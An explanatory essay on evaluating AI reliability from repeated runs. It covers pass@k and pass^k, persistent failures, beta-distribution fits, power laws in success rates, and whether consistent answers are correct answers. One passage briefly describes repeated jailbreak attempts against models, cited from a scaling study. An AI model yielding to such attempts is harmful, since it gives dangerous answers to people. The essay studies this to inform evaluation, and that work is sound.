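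*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported both scores for a GPT-4o agent that had to reproduce published results from the original code and data. On the hardest version of the 45 test tasks, where the agent had to install the required software itself, it averaged 21.5% over three runs, with a pass@3 of 31.1% and a pass^3 of 8.9%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, pass@3 would have been about 52% and pass^3 about 1%.

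With only three runs and k = 3, these percentages come directly from counting tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on 14 tasks and every time on four. If the average comes from the same three runs, there were 29 successes, so the agent solved seven tasks twice and three once. Siegel and colleagues emphasise that the agent did not consistently solve the same tasks, and suggest that rerunning it could improve performance. That applies to the ten tasks with mixed results, but the agent failed 31 others in all three runs.

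### Finding inputs that never succeed

Pass^k is a poor way to find inputs that always fail. An input with p = 0 contributes 0 to pass^8, and an input with p = 0.5 contributes 0.004, so the score hardly distinguishes an input that always fails from one that succeeds half the time. Pass^k also doesn't fall to zero as k grows if some inputs always succeed. Model B's pass^1000 is still 0.9, even though some users' requests fail every time.

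The share of inputs without a single success in k runs, 1 − pass@k, is more useful. An input with p = 0.5 has only a 0.004 probability of failing all eight runs, so nearly all of 1 − pass@8 comes from inputs with much lower success probabilities. Its value is practically zero for Model A and 0.1 for Model B, exactly the share of inputs on which Model B always fails.

At k = 100, Codex still failed every attempt on about 30% of the HumanEval problems. If Codex had failed at the average rate on every problem, 100 attempts would almost certainly have solved them all.

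Even 100 failures don't prove that success is impossible, since the Codex problem with p = 0.005 has a 61% chance of producing them. The quantity 1 − pass@k also misses some persistent failures (inputs with p below 0.5), and it misses more as k grows. An input with p = 0.3, for example, has only a 6% chance of failing eight times in a row. To count persistent failures, a tester needs the number of successes on each input.

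Sometimes a model fails because the task itself is faulty. While building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran gpt-4-turbo more than 40 times on each retail task and checked every task with few or no successes for errors in its instructions. Some problems evidently remained in the benchmark's airline tasks. On its *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, Princeton now calculates the main results on a curated subset of these tasks because it considers this more reliable than using all 50.

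### Picking out the successful attempt

Pass@k describes a user's experience only if there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. A user who picks one of k answers at random is no more likely to get a correct one than a user who receives a single answer. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of choosing the best of k attempts with an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance. No real selection method can beat this oracle, and some do much worse.

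Chen and colleagues measured the difference with Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose among 100 attempts. They then chose without the tests, taking the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, which is roughly the one with the highest probability under the model. This solved 44.5%, so it gave about a sixth of the improvement they got with the tests. Choosing by total log-probability instead of the average could be slightly worse than picking at random.

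The agent in CORE-Bench would face the same difficulty. Siegel and colleagues could grade its answers because they had reproduced every paper by hand three times. A researcher who uses an agent to avoid that work has no such results to compare with, and may not know which of three conflicting answers to believe.

Even with perfect checking, pass@k is not the relevant figure if failed attempts have consequences. A benchmark can restore its database before the next run, but a shop cannot easily undo a refund to the wrong customer. If the result is checked only after the agent has acted, the relevant figure is the average success rate, or pass^k if the same request keeps coming back. Milletarì and Kundu add that on long tasks, retries can take too much time and computing power to be worthwhile, even when one of them succeeds.

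Developers also use pass@k to describe what a model is capable of, whether or not a user could benefit. *What Broke & Why* recommends pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and warns against switching between them to make a result look better. But pass@1 alone is not enough to measure reliability, since it is the same for Models A and B. The distinction still helps describe the effects of training. According to *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning usually raises pass@1 but can lower pass@k, because the model concentrates on its most promising approach and no longer samples unlikely ones that occasionally work.

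A change in temperature can have a similar effect. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to succeed. If a developer reports each score at its own best temperature, the scores describe different set-ups, and no single set-up gives a user both. Milletarì and Kundu note that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model, and neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after further training.

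## How success probabilities are spread across inputs

Pass@k and pass^k each reduce a model's success probabilities to a single number. A tester who runs every input many times can also count how many inputs the model always fails, how many it always passes, and how many have mixed results. Li and colleagues published such counts for 18 models on ThinkingBox-Bench, their set of 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts per task.

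### Similar averages, different distributions

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K3 have average success rates within two percentage points of each other. The standard errors are between 1.6 and 2.0 points, so the averages give no good reason to prefer one model to another. However, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only 129 tasks, compared with 408 for Kimi-K3.

| Model | Average | Never solved | Mixed | Always solved | ICC | Success on a retry after one failure |
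|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 0.82 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 | 0.57 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 58 | 347 | 102 | 0.58 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 0.85 | 9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 0.47 | 30% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the reported averages and standard errors. Squaring the standard error and multiplying by 507 gives the variance of the observed pass rates. Subtracting the sampling variance from 20 runs leaves the between-input variance, which gives the intraclass correlation (ICC). The chance that a second attempt succeeds after the first fails is then μ(1 − ICC), where μ is the average pass rate.

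GPT-6 Astra is close to Model B, which always succeeds or always fails on a given task. Retrying a task that GPT-6 Astra has failed rarely helps, but it will probably complete a task again if it has done so once. Kimi-K3 reliably completes far fewer tasks, but there are also far fewer that it never solves. The same contrast appears higher up the table, where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about one point apart, but Claude Opus 5 has more than twice as many never-solved tasks as GPT-5.4.

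All five models ran at temperature 1.0 with medium reasoning effort, so these settings don't explain the differences. Training that makes a model rely more on the approach it already uses most could produce GPT-6 Astra's pattern, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

Kimi-K3's better chance on a retry helps only users who notice the failure. Across 12 of the models, 85% of failed runs ended with an ordinary closing message, and 81% had also changed something in the database, so the user would often have had no obvious sign that the task had gone wrong.

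(The paper also has a column for pass^20, which it describes as the plug-in estimate. That estimate would normally exceed the share of always-solved tasks, because tasks with 18 or 19 successes add to it. For Claude Opus 5, the published 47.53% is exactly 241/507, so the column seems to mix two estimators. The counts are safer for comparing models.)

### Differences between kinds of task

The 507 tasks come from five domains. Kimi-K3 averaged 82% on retail tasks, the highest of any model, but only 41% on support for a bank's employees. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B averaged 64% on retail and 48% on bank support. Kimi-K3 has the higher overall average, 57% compared with 52%, so a bank that chose between the two by that average would pick the model that does worse on bank support.

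However, differences between the five domain averages explain only about a sixth of the between-input variance for Kimi-K3 and about 3% for GPT-6 Astra. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's variation is between tasks in the same domain, so a separate average for each domain would not show which tasks it fails.

Some failures come from an obstacle that is part of the task. In one bank-support task, a recently promoted employee with read-only access to an administration tool asks for write access. The bank's policy is to treat an upgrade as a new access request. In a failed run, the agent tried to grant the new access directly, received an error because the employee already had access, and did not recover. Any run that takes this approach will meet the same error. On average, 80% of a model's failed runs contained a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did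 not recover. The labelling rule checks for this problem first, so the figure may include runs in which something else also went wrong.

### What 20 failures in a row prove

When a task has no successes in 20 runs, the usual upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value at which 20 straight failures would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.139.

A model that has failed 20 times out of 20 could therefore still succeed on about one attempt in seven. Likewise, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a success probability as low as 86.1%. But 20 failures are ample evidence of a persistent failure, which only requires p to be below 0.5, because at p = 0.5 the chance of 20 failures in a row is less than one in a million.

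GPT-6 Astra's 147 never-solved tasks include only tasks with no successes, so pooling their 2,940 failures can't show that p is practically zero on all of them. If a model had a 5% chance of success per attempt on each of 1,000 tasks, about 360 of them would still have no successes after 20 attempts.

A faulty task or grader can also produce 20 failures. In ThinkingBox-Bench, comparing models helps to rule out the simplest fault, which is a task with no outcome that an agent can reach and the grader accepts. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, so it must have solved at least 116 of the 147 that GPT-6 Astra never solved.

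Each task has exactly one correct final database state. Li and colleagues reviewed every task by hand to exclude requests with several defensible outcomes, but they may have missed some. If a task has two reasonable solutions and the grader accepts only one, a model that consistently chooses the other will always fail, while a less consistent model will sometimes pass. A tester should therefore read what the model did before treating a task it never solved as evidence of a weakness.

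Errors can occur at the other end too. On 477 of the tasks, the grader checks the database and ignores the agent's final message, so an agent that made the right change but described it wrongly to the user would pass.

### What training changed

The further training that Milletarì and Kundu studied in Qwen3.8-27B was reinforcement learning on other business tasks, with a reward for each attempt that passed the grader. The model's average success rate on the 507 test tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90.

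Pass@20 barely changed, and the 95% confidence interval for the change included zero, as it did for pass@5. Of the 54 tasks the model had never solved before training, it solved 19 at least once afterwards. Since pass@20 barely changed, a similar number of tasks must have gone from at least one success to none. Some of these changes are luck, because a task with a 5% success probability can easily have a success in one set of 20 runs and none in the next.

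If training raises p on a task from 0.3 to 0.9, the user's experience improves greatly, but pass@20 for that task only rises from 0.999 to 1. The result therefore means the model improved mainly on tasks it could already do sometimes. Milletarì and Kundu interpret it this way and add that pass^k rose more noticeably.

The choice of training tasks may have contributed. Li and colleagues, who describe the training, first estimated how often the original model solved each candidate task, then left out the very easy tasks and those it seemed to solve less than 8% of the time. The model also learns by comparing good and bad attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. The study is good evidence about this training run, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning can never help with a model's hardest inputs.

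### Tasks that most agents get wrong

The never-solved tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench have no obvious common feature, but *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a group of failures that share one. It tested 13 agents on 97 data-analysis tasks modelled on industrial quality control, which has explicit rules about which checks must succeed before an engineer may go on to the next analysis. For example, an engineer should calculate how well a manufacturing process meets its specifications only if the process is stable, because otherwise the result is meaningless.

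In 18 of the tasks, a check fails and the agent has to switch to a different analysis. Each agent tried every task three times. The number of these 18 tasks that an agent solved all three times (pass^3) was zero for 11 of the 13 agents and at most two for any agent.

An agent can have a pass^3 of zero even if some of its attempts succeed. With a 20% chance of success on each attempt, it would have an 87% chance of scoring zero across 18 tasks. The first attempts are better evidence. Of the 234 first attempts by the 13 agents, only six followed the correct route, and in 216 the agent calculated the forbidden figures.

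Six successes out of 234 is an average of about 2.6%. If the true average over these combinations of agent and task is close to that, at most about 5% of them can have a success probability of 0.5 or higher, because a larger share would raise the average above that level. So nearly all of the combinations must be persistent failures. One run of each task can establish this when the group's average is very low, but three runs of a single task could not.

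Failures can be concentrated in one type of input. Peng and colleagues built pairs of tasks in which the agent reaches the same point in the same project, but a check succeeds in one version and fails in the other. The agents took the right step 92% of the time when the check succeeded, but only 19% of the time when it failed. They would therefore average much higher on a test set in which checks rarely fail.

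These failures also depend on the instructions and the grader. Telling the agents that a justified stop counts as finishing the task raised GPT-6 Astra's correct decisions after a failed check from 23% to 79%, but lowered its correct decisions after a successful check from 82% to 67%. The grader marks a run as wrong if the agent performs a forbidden calculation, even if the final report doesn't use it. Experts read the reports from 32 such failures, drawn from all the tasks with a failed check. Seventeen reports relied on the invalid result or recommended an action that the check had ruled out, while the other 15 withheld the result or used an acceptable alternative. The number of persistent failures may therefore be considerably smaller if only the final report is judged.

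### The two ends of the distribution

When k is large, pass@k depends on the inputs with success probabilities near 0 and pass^k depends on those near 1, and the same mathematics applies in both cases.

On a single input, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Researchers who averaged over many inputs found that, for large k, the share of inputs without a success fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of k such as 1/k or 1/√k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how exponential declines on every input can average to a power law.

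Suppose that, near p = 0, the density of success probabilities behaves like C p^(b − 1) for some positive constants C and b. The smaller b is, the more inputs lie very close to zero. For large k and small p, (1 − p)^k is approximately e^(−kp). Averaging this over the inputs gives

1 − pass@k = E[(1 − p)^k] ≈ ∫ C p^(b − 1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) / k^b,

where the integral runs from 0 upwards and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Inputs with p well above 1/k have almost certainly had a success by the kth attempt. The remaining failures come from inputs with p around 1/k or lower, and as k grows these are harder and harder inputs. Doubling the number of attempts divides the share of inputs without a success by 2^b.

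Schaeffer and colleagues state the theorem for −log(pass@k), which is almost equal to 1 − pass@k when pass@k is close to 1. They also prove the converse under mild regularity assumptions. If −log(pass@k) follows a power law for large k, the density of success probabilities near zero must too.

They checked the explanation on two sets of earlier results. In one, a family of small language models attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, attackers repeatedly tried to get well-known models to give harmful answers to 159 prompts. On each problem or prompt, −log(pass@k) declined exponentially, as the explanation predicts. The averages across problems or prompts followed power laws, except for one model, Llama 3 8B. Attackers succeeded on every prompt with this model within the number of attempts they made, so it had no cluster of prompts with success probabilities near zero, and its average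 declined faster than a power law.

The result for pass^k comes from exchanging success and failure. On an input with failure probability q = 1 − p, pass^k is (1 − q)^k. Suppose that the density of success probabilities near 1 behaves like D (1 − p)^(a − 1) for positive constants D and a. The same integral then gives

pass^k ≈ D Γ(a) / k^a.

Both formulas assume that no input has a success probability of exactly 0 or 1. If the model is certain to fail on a share m of inputs, pass@k levels off at 1 − m. If it is certain to succeed on a share m, pass^k levels off at m. Both cases apply to Model B.

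### Beta distributions

A beta distribution is a convenient way to describe models between A and B. Its density is proportional to

p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1),

so α determines the shape near 0 and β the shape near 1. They take the places of b and a in the power laws above. The mean is α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(α + β + 1).

With α = 9 and β = 1, written Beta(9, 1), the density is 9p^8 and the mean is 0.9. Pass^k is easy to calculate:

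pass^k = ∫ p^k × 9p^8 dp = 9 / (k + 9),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Pass^8 is therefore 9/17, or about 0.53. For large k this is close to 9/k, which is the power law with a = 1. If a tester assumed that every input had a success probability of 0.9, the prediction at k = 50 would be 0.005, whereas the true value would be 0.15.

Dividing both parameters by ten gives Beta(0.9, 0.1), which has the same mean but much more weight near 0 and 1.

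| Distribution of p | Mean | ICC | pass^8 | pass@8 | Share of inputs with p below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 0.9 everywhere | 0.90 | 0 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.2% |
| Beta(0.9, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 7.7% |
| Model B: 1 on 90% of inputs, 0 on 10% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10% |

Under a Beta(0.9, 0.1) distribution, 7.7% of inputs are persistent failures, but only about 2% of inputs would fail eight times in a row, so most persistent failures succeed occasionally.

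A beta distribution has two parameters, so the average and the ICC determine it completely, and we can test whether it describes a real model. GPT-6 Astra's average and ICC give α ≈ 0.10 and β ≈ 0.07. With 20 runs per task, this distribution predicts about 150 never-solved tasks and 232 always-solved ones, which very closely matches the actual 147 and 231. For GPT-5.4, the same method predicts about 42 and 158, but the actual numbers were 45 and 128, so it overestimates the number of always-solved tasks by almost a quarter.

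### Why larger values of k need an assumption

A tester with 20 runs per input may want to know pass@k or pass^k for a k of several hundred. This could matter to a company whose system handles the same request every day, or to one worried about an attacker who can try thousands of times.

The data cannot settle the question, even with an unlimited number of inputs. With N runs per input, the chance of exactly c successes is the average over inputs of

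C(N, c) p^c (1 − p)^(N − c).

This expression has no power of p higher than p^N when multiplied out, so the results depend on the distribution only through the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^N. These averages are enough to calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to N. For larger k, both scores also depend on averages of higher powers, which the data can only narrow to a range. One run per input could not separate Model A from Model B for this reason, and 20 runs per input cannot separate two models whose averages are the same up to p^20 and differ only for higher powers.

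GPT-6 Astra failed 147 tasks in all 20 runs, and its pass@k at large k depends heavily on its chances of solving them. If it has no chance on any of them, pass@k will stay at 71% however large k becomes. If its success probabilities follow the fitted beta distribution, pass@2,000 will be about 81%. If p is 0.001 on each of the 147 tasks, pass@2,000 will be about 96%. A task with p = 0.001 has a 98% chance of failing all 20 runs, so 20 runs can hardly distinguish it from a task the model can never solve.

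The 231 always-solved tasks create as much uncertainty in the other direction. They contribute about 46 percentage points to pass^2,000 if success is certain on all of them, but only about 6 if p is 0.999 on each.

Sampling cannot show how success probabilities are distributed below about 1/N, so Schaeffer and colleagues count the inputs that fall into this lowest range, fit a family of distributions (such as a stretched or compressed beta) to all the counts, and use the fitted curve for larger k. On artificial data with a known power law, their estimates of the exponent had about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which extends a straight line through the measured scores on logarithmic scales. Their method also worked well when the fitted family was slightly wrong.

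That test shows that the method finds a power law efficiently when there is one, but not that a new set of inputs has one. The fit uses the number of inputs in the lowest range but has no information about where they lie within it, so their estimated distribution there depends on the chosen family of curves. The data would look the same whether success on a group of inputs was impossible or just very unlikely.

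Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the power laws arise partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers pay more attention to results with a striking pattern. If so, there is little reason to expect the same curve for the requests a system receives in actual use. A tester who needs pass@200 for a particular system can avoid assuming that curve by making at least 200 runs on each input, or on a random sample of inputs if that is too many runs.

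## Consistent answers and correct answers

Consistency is how much repeated runs on the same input agree, whether or not they are right. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 complete about the same share of the tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench, but GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent, both on the tasks it completes and on those it fails. Several research methods treat agreement between runs as a sign that an answer is correct. These methods catch errors that change from run to run but miss errors that stay the same.

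### What the runs agree on

Two runs can agree in their verdict, their answer or their steps. Their verdicts agree if the grader passes both or fails both, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)² on an input with success probability p. Runs with the same verdict can still give different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B what the stard10 protein does. The reference answer is that it transfers lipids (fats and similar molecules). One response described a role in cell migration, another in the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and a third in regulating the mTOR pathway. A pass-or-fail grader would fail all three, so their verdicts would agree.

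Comparing answers also requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, point out that "the same" means different things under a measure of shared words, a measure of similar meaning and a language-model judge. For code, they suggest checking whether both programs pass the tests. The wrong rule can count compatible answers as disagreeing. For example, when Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a television service, their software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

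For agents, consistency in the steps matters too. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, such as scheduling and retrieving data. Agreement on which tools to use and in what order averaged 0.87 out of 1, but agreement on the arguments (the details passed to each tool) averaged 0.69. For example, two runs could both open the calendar and create a meeting, but on different days. Runs also sometimes reach the same answer through different steps.

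### Four combinations

Suppose a shop's policy entitles a customer to a refund, and an agent handles the identical request ten times.

| | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Approves 10 times | Refuses 10 times |
| Inconsistent | Approves 7 times, refuses 3 | Approves 3 times, refuses 7 |

Both cases in the right-hand column are persistent failures. Someone who compared the ten runs without knowing the policy would see a problem in the bottom row, but could not tell ten correct approvals from ten wrong refusals.

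Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how common the four combinations are. Four models each answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more. Depending on the model, the shares of questions were:

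| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 25–68% | 5.5–10% |
| Inconsistent | 8–38% | 6–19% |

Accuracy was 82–87% on questions answered consistently and 41–65% on those answered inconsistently. Much of this gap reflects difficulty, since easy questions tend to get answers that are both consistent and correct. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and correctness was strong for Gemini 3 Pro, weak for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and absent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

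Consistent answers to the hardest questions were usually wrong. Models answered a hard question consistently in 61 cases, and the grader marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", but more than half of the 61 were still wrong. A high error rate is unsurprising here, because Mehta defined hard questions as those the models usually got wrong, but comparing the runs would not have revealed these errors.

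### A score for repeated verdicts

Rabanser and colleagues include outcome consistency, which measures agreement in verdicts, among their twelve measures of agent reliability. If p̂ is the observed success rate on an input, the score is

outcome consistency = average over inputs of (2p̂ − 1)².

An input scores 1 when p̂ is either 1 or 0, and scores 0 when p̂ is 0.5. An agent that fails every time therefore gets the maximum score, as Princeton's *Methodology* page for the project states. If a developer improved an agent from always failing on an input to succeeding half the time, its score on that input would fall from 1 to 0.

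With many runs, the score is 1 minus four times the within-input variance, since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p). That gives 0.64 for Model A and 1 for Model B. On ThinkingBox-Bench, the same formula gives about 0.85 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.48 for Kimi-K3. About a third of GPT-6 Astra's score comes from the 147 tasks it never solved.

In a more extreme case, Raj and colleagues changed the required format for function calls from JSON to XML, two common ways of writing structured data. An agent using Kimi-K2 then produced XML with mismatched tags and missing brackets, and its accuracy fell to 0.001. Because it failed almost every time, its outcome consistency on the XML tasks alone would have to be above 0.99.

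(The *Methodology* page gives an earlier formula, which Rabanser and colleagues replaced after readers found a mistake. It divided the variance of the observed outcomes by p̂(1 − p̂), a ratio that is the same for every mixed result. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored 0, just like one that succeeded three times. The new formula gives 0.36 and 0.04. It is still somewhat generous with few runs, because an input with p = 0.5 averages 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.)

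Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from the airline part of τ-bench, after excluding 24 that earlier researchers had found faulty. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and recent models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *Key Findings* page suggests this may be because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

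Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks than on its easier ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is probably because the models failed the hard tasks every time. If so, their higher consistency scores on the hard tasks reflect worse performance.

They deliberately designed their measures to be separate from accuracy. Outcome consistency makes up one ninth of their overall reliability score, alongside measures such as how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The overall score doesn't include accuracy, so a buyer needs to look at both.

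### Disagreement as a warning

If a question has only one right answer and two runs give different answers, at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Two runs that agree may still have made the same mistake.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2024, turns disagreement into a number. A program samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In the simplest version, if s(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

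semantic entropy = −Σ s(c) ln s(c).

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. When the entropy is high, a system can warn the user or decline to answer.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details, such as the random seed, confabulations. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The methods they compared it with scored about 0.69 or 0.70.

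If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is 0, as it is for ten right answers. Taking more samples does not help, nor does any other measure based only on how much the answers agree. A majority vote also cannot correct an error that most samples share. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

### Errors that repeat every time

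Tan, Sun and colleagues studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They took a model's answer under greedy decoding, then drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

This definition is narrower than persistent failure, since a model that gives a different wrong answer every time also fails persistently. A model that meets the definition may still be able to answer correctly. Even after fifteen identical samples, it could still give a different answer up to 18% of the time (at 95% confidence), and a higher temperature might make different answers more common.

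Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not continue in current ones.

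Mehta's more recent results fit the same pattern, although Mehta measures consistency by steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and most consistent of the four models, and 61% of its errors were on questions where it was consistent. The figure was 25% for Llama 3.1 70B, which had the most varied runs.

Tan and colleagues then tested four ways of detecting errors on three of these models and on Mistral-12b. Each test mixed correct answers with only one kind of error. The table shows the range of AUROC across the models and the two question sets.

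| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe, plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was the best training-free method for detecting inconsistent errors in nearly every test, but it was often worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent ones. This is because the model varies its answers to some questions it gets right, which gives those answers higher entropy than errors it repeats every time. A user who trusted the lowest-entropy answers would therefore accept some wrong answers.

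A probe is a small classifier trained on right and wrong answers to detect errors from the model's internal activity. It did much better, but its scores for self-consistent errors fell to 0.69–0.79 when Tan and colleagues trained it on one question set and tested it on the other.

As a remedy, they give a second model the question and the first model's answer, train another probe on the second model's internal states, and combine the two probes' scores. They based this on their finding that different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B's error was self-consistent.

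Differences between the models may not fully explain the improvement. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on Llama3.1-70B raised this to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination gave no weight to the first model's probe and scored 0.869. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's greater knowledge. But using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the second model also raised the AUROC, to 0.845, and that model can hardly have had more knowledge than Qwen2.5-7B.

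### Consistency and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, report that more consistent models are more vulnerable to certain medical mistakes. They measure consistency by comparing a model's responses to two related prompts, rather than its responses across repeated runs on one input. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then try to answer the rewritten question. Or it might write an example of a concept and then judge whether the example is valid. The model is consistent if its second response fits the first.

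They applied 12 such tests to ten models and adjusted the scores for chance agreement. They also measured how often each model repeated mistakes from a collection confirmed by doctors, such as advice that left out a safety warning. The comparison covered 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept and controlled for accuracy on a standard medical benchmark. An increase of 0.1 in the consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

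The 440 pairs provide limited evidence because the link is almost entirely between the ten models, which differ in many other ways. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The result also depends heavily on one test, which measures whether a model will endorse a correct answer with an incomplete explanation.

A tendency to say yes could explain much of the link. A model that approves whatever it has written will look consistent on many of these tests and might also miss gaps in medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig say their study does not establish a cause, and that more work is needed to separate this tendency from consistency.

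The finding also does not apply to agreement between reruns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most consistent runs in Mehta's experiment but did poorly on several of the tests in which a model checks its own work. The study does show that a model's approval of its own output is weak evidence that the output is safe.

### Why consistency is still useful

Consistency can be valuable even when it doesn't make answers more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that, given the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. Customers in the same position would get different decisions, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims. An agent that always refused would at least treat them equally, but every refusal would be wrong if they were all entitled to refunds.

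Consistent steps also make an agent's work easier to audit and undo. Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency isn't always desirable, because a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use.

Repeatable failures are also easier to fix. If an agent has failed an input on every one of many runs, a single success after a change is good evidence that the change had an effect. If it failed only one run in ten, a developer needs 29 successes in a row before luck becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

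Low agreement is still a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. In Mehta's experiment, measures of disagreement detected wrong majority answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. On a subset of 100 questions, they did better than the models' stated confidence, which was close to chance. The weakest result was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose errors were mostly consistent.

Mehta also tested a system that answers only when three runs agree. For three of the models, this raised accuracy from 74–82% to about 88%, but left 38–46% of questions unanswered. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by only about one point, to 73%. About one in eight unanimous answers from the other three models was still wrong. Because the runs agree on these wrong answers, finding them requires another check, such as a reference answer or a different model.

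## What counts as the same input, and when a failure is random

The success probability p(x) describes repeated runs on the same input, so its value depends on what the tester keeps the same. The random seed, the exact wording, a simulated user's replies and the other requests on the server can each stay fixed or vary between runs. These choices determine how much of the variance counts as within-input and how much as between-input, so a failure that looks random under one choice can look certain under another.

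### The seed as part of the input

Software usually picks tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. If nothing else varies, the prompt and the seed together determine the output, and therefore whether the run succeeds. If a tester counts the pair as the input, each input gives the same result every time, so its success probability is 0 or 1. The within-input variance is then zero, and the between-input variance equals the total, μ(1 − μ). If the tester counts only the prompt as the input, p(x) is the share of seeds that lead to success.

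Models A and B look the same when each prompt-seed pair counts as one input, because each model always succeeds on 90% of pairs and always fails on the other 10%. But Model A fails on a tenth of the seeds for any given prompt, so a new seed usually works, while Model B fails on a tenth of the prompts with every seed.

Retrying a failed prompt on Model A can help only if the seed changes. Suppose a company uses one fixed seed for every request to make its product repeatable. Model A will then always fail on the same prompts, about a tenth of them, just as Model B does. Retrying will be useless, although the average success rate is still 90%. Storing the first answer to each prompt and reusing it has the same effect.

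### Temperature zero

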